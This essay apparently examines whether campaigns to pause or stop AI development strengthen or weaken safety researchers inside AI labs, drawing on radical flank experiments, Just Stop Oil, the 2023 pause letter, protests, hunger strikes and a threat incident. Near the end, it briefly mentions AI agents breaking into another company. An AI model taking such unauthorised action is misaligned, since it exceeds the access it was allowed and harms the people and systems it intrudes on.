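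| Google should publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report | About two weeks after the early complaints | It published a short report | It had always planned to publish one | Its own release schedule |
| Anthropic should keep its promises about pausing | Three months after Samin's complaint | It dropped the pledge to pause | Competitors might not pause | Competition, which also explains similar retreats elsewhere |
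| Labs should pause training | More than three years after the 2023 letter | Limited pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Accidents, and the need for better safeguards | The accidents |
| Labs should earn better safety grades | Under two years | Some higher grades and fuller safety frameworks | None that mentions the grades | New laws, or more generous reviewers |

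## Do calls to stop AI development weaken or strengthen moderates?

The 2023 open letter did not get any lab to stop work, but a campaign that fails to get what it demands can still change how people treat those who ask for less. Suppose a safety researcher wants her lab to delay a model by a month so her team can finish testing it. If protesters want the lab to close, her request may look modest, or her managers may decide that she and the protesters want the same thing and trust her less.

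Sociologists call either result a radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines describes a process involving a movement's radicals, its moderates and outside third parties, which can help or harm the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. A group counts as radical when the relevant audience sees its aims, language or tactics as less legitimate, so the same group can be radical to one audience and moderate to another.

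Haines studied the money that American civil rights organisations raised in the 1960s. According to Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, he concluded that more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. Money is closer to bargaining power than popularity is, because an organisation can spend it. But it is hard to tell from historical cases whether the radicalism or the moderates' success came first. Radicals may turn to harsher tactics because moderates are already winning all the attention and support, which would make it look as if the radicals had caused that success.

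### Experiments on the public

In the first online experiment in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some, chosen at random, read that its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The others read that its members blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about the radical tactics, compared with 5.01 among the rest.

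In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, support for the moderates averaged 73.15 on a 100-point scale among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.31 among those who had not. The difference in each experiment was about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small. In either experiment, there is about a 54 percent chance that a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a random person who had not, compared with 50 percent if reading about them made no difference.

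In the first experiment, harsh tactics reduced support for the radical group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. A movement with only one organisation would have lost support overall.

The moderates seem to have benefited from the contrast with the radical group's tactics. After reading about the entrails, people thought a group that sang and made speeches outside factory farms was less radical, and they identified with it more. Simpson and colleagues also varied the radical group's aims, telling some participants that it wanted better conditions on farms and others that it wanted to end the eating of animals. This made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment.

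Most calls to stop AI have a radical aim but use ordinary tactics, such as a letter, a march or a book. Based on these results, such calls should do little to make safety staff look more or less reasonable.

In the climate experiment, the radical tactics that did help the moderates were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The same tactics would be disastrous if used against an AI lab. A member of the public can read about such attacks and warm to a gentler climate group, but safety staff work for the lab, and the attacks would be on their colleagues.

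Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may favour a positive result. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which sharpens the contrast. Someone who hears about a protest in March and meets a moderate in June may remember only that "those people" are extreme. Outside the experiment, a movement's opponents can also try hard to persuade people that the radicals and the moderates are one group.

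The preprint *They're going too far* reports a later experiment on what moderates can do about that, using a sample of 1,407 Austrian adults representative by age, gender and region. The presence of climate radicals raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, compared with endorsing them. *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a post on the blog Climate Matters, suggests that moderates and radicals should stress the grievances they share. Moderates can do both by agreeing about the problem while condemning the tactic, though a hostile newspaper may report only the agreement.

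Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran two experiments with invented newspaper articles, one about a British campaign against a university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 people) and the other about an American movement against fracking (455 people). A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British case. In the American case it reduced support for the radicals instead, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics than others did. Safety staff are among the audiences most sympathetic to campaigns against AI risk, so they may react more strongly than the general public to campaigners' tactics.

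### Studies that found harm

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff on how extreme protest affects support for the cause itself. The movements studied included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People identified less with a cause when they saw its protests as highly disruptive or harmful to others. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, because the actions that attract attention also put people off. Two of the three also worked on the experiments that found a benefit to moderates. The findings are compatible, since a protest can make people dislike the protesters and still make a more moderate group look better.

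It is less clear whether extreme protests also reduce support for the wider movement. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports harm both to the movement and to policies for limiting climate change. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists blockading and spray-painting property. The extreme protest reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement.

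*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found much the same in Germany. About 1,700 volunteers read a news report of a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in the others they blocked the street. Readers thought worse of the protest when it blocked the street, but supported the protesters' demands just as much. The volunteers were recruited online, two-thirds were men, and they rated the peaceful protest 8 out of 11, so they were probably friendlier to climate activism than Germans as a whole.

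In these studies, activists who use harsh tactics usually lose support, while moderates in the same movement sometimes gain a little. The evidence on whether these tactics harm the cause is mixed. None of the experiments measured how a company's managers treat employees who share some of the activists' worries.

### Just Stop Oil

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing its gantries. Social Change Lab, which had learned the dates beforehand, commissioned a survey of 1,741 people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) is based on that survey.

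The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to increase more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by 0.09 points and identification with the group by 0.14.

Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of Just Stop Oil. If the estimates are in the same units as the survey answers, this increase would add about 0.02 points of support for Friends of the Earth, a third of the 0.06-point rise over the fortnight. The rest must have come from something else, possibly the United Nations climate conference COP27, which took place at the same time and was in the news every day.

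The protests also didn't seem to help the policies that both groups wanted. Support for climate policy rose between the surveys, but it rose slightly less among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, though that difference could be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with support rising among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth and falling among those who didn't.

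In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) looked at the group's whole three-year campaign. They ask whether a disruptive movement turned the public against its demand, turned the public against the movement itself, made policy on the demand worse, or brought repression. They find that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public against its demand. Public worry about climate change barely moved, and support for banning new oil and gas licences dipped in 2023 but had recovered by early 2025. They blame the dip mostly on what the government was saying about energy security.

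The effects on the movement were harder to judge. Only 16 percent of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. In a survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. In one poll, 29 percent of people favoured prison for nonviolent, disruptive protest in general. In another, a majority approved of the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil's members, so naming the group apparently made people harsher.

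A government minister also called the opposition Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil", even though Labour's leader had described the group as pathetic. A lab executive who wanted to discredit a safety team could similarly link it to the protesters outside, and the team's efforts to distance itself from them would help only if the audience was willing to notice.

### Protests and share prices

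Protests have hurt companies' share prices. Between 1962 and 1990, the *New York Times* reported 342 protests against American companies for which share prices are available. Over the 26 days around each protest, the company's shares returned on average 1 percent less than the market and their own history predicted. The shortfall was 0.4 percent after excluding cases where another event, such as a takeover or a lawsuit, affected the company in the same weeks.

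Share prices fell more after protests about workers or consumers, and after protests that got more newspaper coverage. Each additional paragraph of coverage was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a percent. The size of the crowd and the threat of a boycott made no detectable difference. Companies that had been in the news a lot beforehand lost less, perhaps because investors already knew the bad news about them.

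A share price measures what investors expect, so these results suggest that protest can worry a company's investors. They don't show whether managers listened more to employees who agreed with the protesters. They may also overstate the pressure on AI labs, which are among the most heavily covered companies in the world. When the 2023 letter appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and DeepMind was a small part of Google.

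### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it. Within days of its publication, Yudkowsky became the letter's own radical flank by writing in *Time* that the world should shut down large training runs indefinitely. He had refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

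The labs continued development. That April, Altman said that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI wasn't then training GPT-5. He refused politely and didn't treat the signatories as enemies.

The angriest response came from other critics of the industry. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that researchers working on the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing, complained that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers. Some of these researchers thought talk of extinction distracted regulators and funders from people the technology was already hurting. Some had suffered professionally for raising such harms, often at companies that later invested in work on catastrophic risk. People worried about extinction,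 in turn, thought their critics answered arguments with insults like "fearmongering".

This dispute doesn't fit the radical flank effect well, though it looks like a movement splitting over its radicals. The letter's critics thought it focused on the wrong problem, not that it was too hard on the labs, and a gentler letter about extinction would have annoyed them just as much. Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposed camps a caricature, and point out that both support many of the same laws and doubt that technology companies take ethics seriously.

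The quarrel could still have hurt safety staff, because a public fight makes alliances across factions rarer. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose agreement is persuasive because nobody expects it. If a researcher known for work on racial bias backs a safety team's request for outside testing, executives can't dismiss it as one faction's obsession.

The letter may also have helped moderates. In mid-May 2023, Altman avoided mentioning extinction when a senator asked him about his worst fears. Two weeks later he, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't ask labs to pause or take any other action, so it was easy to sign compared with a demand to stop training. Afterwards, an employee who raised the subject at work could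 point to the chief executive's signature.

The sequence fits a positive flank effect, but other events could explain it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week before the letter, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May to speak about the dangers of AI. Altman had written about extinction years earlier, so he may have needed little persuading. Crediting the letter would require evidence that one of the three leaders had refused to sign such a statement before March, or signed this one because it was milder than the letter.

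### Protests and hunger strikes

Two groups have since held street protests to press this demand. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems and keeps its protests legal. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AGI, and its members have been arrested for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

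PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development, but it sometimes makes more moderate demands. Its letter about Google's late safety report asked the company to keep a promise, and dozens of members of parliament signed it. This suggests that an organisation with a radical aim can win support for a small request, at least from politicians.

Stop AI's blockades are closer to the tactics that produced flank effects in the experiments, though far milder than those involving stones and entrails. The German study suggests that the public would think worse of the blockaders without changing its mind about AI. Employees whose workplace is blocked might be less forgiving, but the study didn't test how people react when protesters block the way to their own workplace.

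In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop its work. Michaël Trazzi and then Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, though Trazzi asked for something narrower. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading labs agreed to stop too. All three ended their strikes without getting what they asked for.

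A hunger strike is an extreme tactic that harms only the person who uses it. Joly and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Arves and others in which people who read that a rebel group used hunger strikes or demonstrations viewed it more favourably, while sit-ins and blockades made no difference. This may be why a hunger striker is harder to dismiss than someone blocking a door. But a company that gives in to a hunger strike may expect more of them, so its leaders have a reason to refuse even a request they find sensible.

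Safety staff could also repeat Trazzi's demand without sounding like activists. Hassabis had already said that he might slow down near superintelligence, and an Anthropic employee had said on LessWrong that a long global moratorium would be better than the present course. An employee could ask at a staff meeting why the company wouldn't say in public what its leaders said in conversation. The strikes' effect on safety staff depends on whether they felt more able to ask this afterwards or were afraid of being linked with the strikers. Researchers could find out by interviewing staff at both labs, if they kept the names confidential.

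### Threats and violence

Replies to Ben Hoffman's 2017 post about OpenAI showed that fear of violence predates all of these campaigns, but Yudkowsky's *Time* article made the subject harder to avoid. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban, which some readers took as encouraging violence. He answered that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, as they do with other treaties, and that individual attacks would be wrong and wouldn't work. That distinction is real, but it gets lost when someone repeats the sentence about airstrikes to a colleague who hasn't read the article.

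In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat, which it connected to a man from Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member who wouldn't give him access to its money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. Other members feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI said it had called the police, warned the companies' security teams and expelled him, and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

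OpenAI's warning linked the threat to a person's membership of a group, which is a weaker claim than saying the group's language caused it. A man who has just attacked a fellow campaigner may be dangerous whatever he has read about AI. But we can't rule out that the language influenced him, since someone who sincerely believes a company is about to kill everyone can reason his way to violence without being told to. Campaigners can lower that risk by explaining why violence is wrong as often as they warn how dangerous AI is.

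Stop AI's members reported one of their own, which is about the strongest form of distancing available. On the Austrian evidence, this should protect moderates, but it probably does less for safety staff. After a threat, a lab will tighten security, and some of the new rules may limit whom employees can talk to outside the company. Those rules most affect the employees who most often have reason to talk to outsiders, and they can stay in place long after the incident has been forgotten.

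### What moderates can bargain with

Safety staff can look reasonable without having power, since a lab may like them very much and still give them nothing. In the inequality p*G* + *s* > *dC*, *s* is the bargaining power that safety staff gain or lose, and the public's opinion of them is only part of it.

Radicals can raise moderates' bargaining power by making refusal risky. Suppose a safety team's request would cost the lab *k*. If the lab refuses, there is some added chance *q* that the radicals get what they want, at a cost of *L*. A lab that cares only about money should grant the request when

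*k* < *qL*

Suppose a lab's safety team wants a month's delay that would cost $200 million, and a government order to stop training would cost $20 billion. If refusing the delay raises the chance of such an order by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is $400 million and the lab should agree. If refusing raises it by only half a point, the expected loss is $100 million and the lab should refuse. The figures are invented, but they show why executives have to believe that the radicals might win. Otherwise, a small protest may do nothing for safety staff, even when everyone admires the protesters.

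Probably few of them believed it in 2023. By the summer of 2026, asking for a slowdown had become respectable, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Those employees might once have looked radical, but they now look moderate next to people who want to stop AI altogether. The campaigns may have caused some of this change. But OpenAI's agents had also just broken into another company, and accidents raise *q* much faster than marches do.

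For peaceful calls to stop, *s* is probably close to zero, and slightly positive when safety staff have a smaller, specific request ready. In the experiments, radical tactics produced only small gains, and radical aims produced almost none. The labs' public responses to the letter and the strikes were dismissive but gave no sign that they blamed their own safety teams. Threats against employees, however, make *s* negative because they frighten the colleagues whom safety staff need to persuade.

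Neel Nanda's worry that lab leaders would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers still deserves weight, since he works at a lab. But the events he thought had already done this damage, the waves of departures from OpenAI and the attempt to remove Altman, were the actions of insiders. An executive deciding how far to trust a safety team has much better evidence about the team than public criticism from outsiders.

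Safety staff can protect themselves by keeping their distance from the campaigners, but this harms both groups somewhat. If every respected researcher at a lab says publicly that the people calling for a halt are wrong, *q* falls, and the lab has less reason to settle for the researchers' smaller request. The researchers would do better to condemn threats and blockades, if they object to them, and say honestly how much of the campaigners' fear they share.
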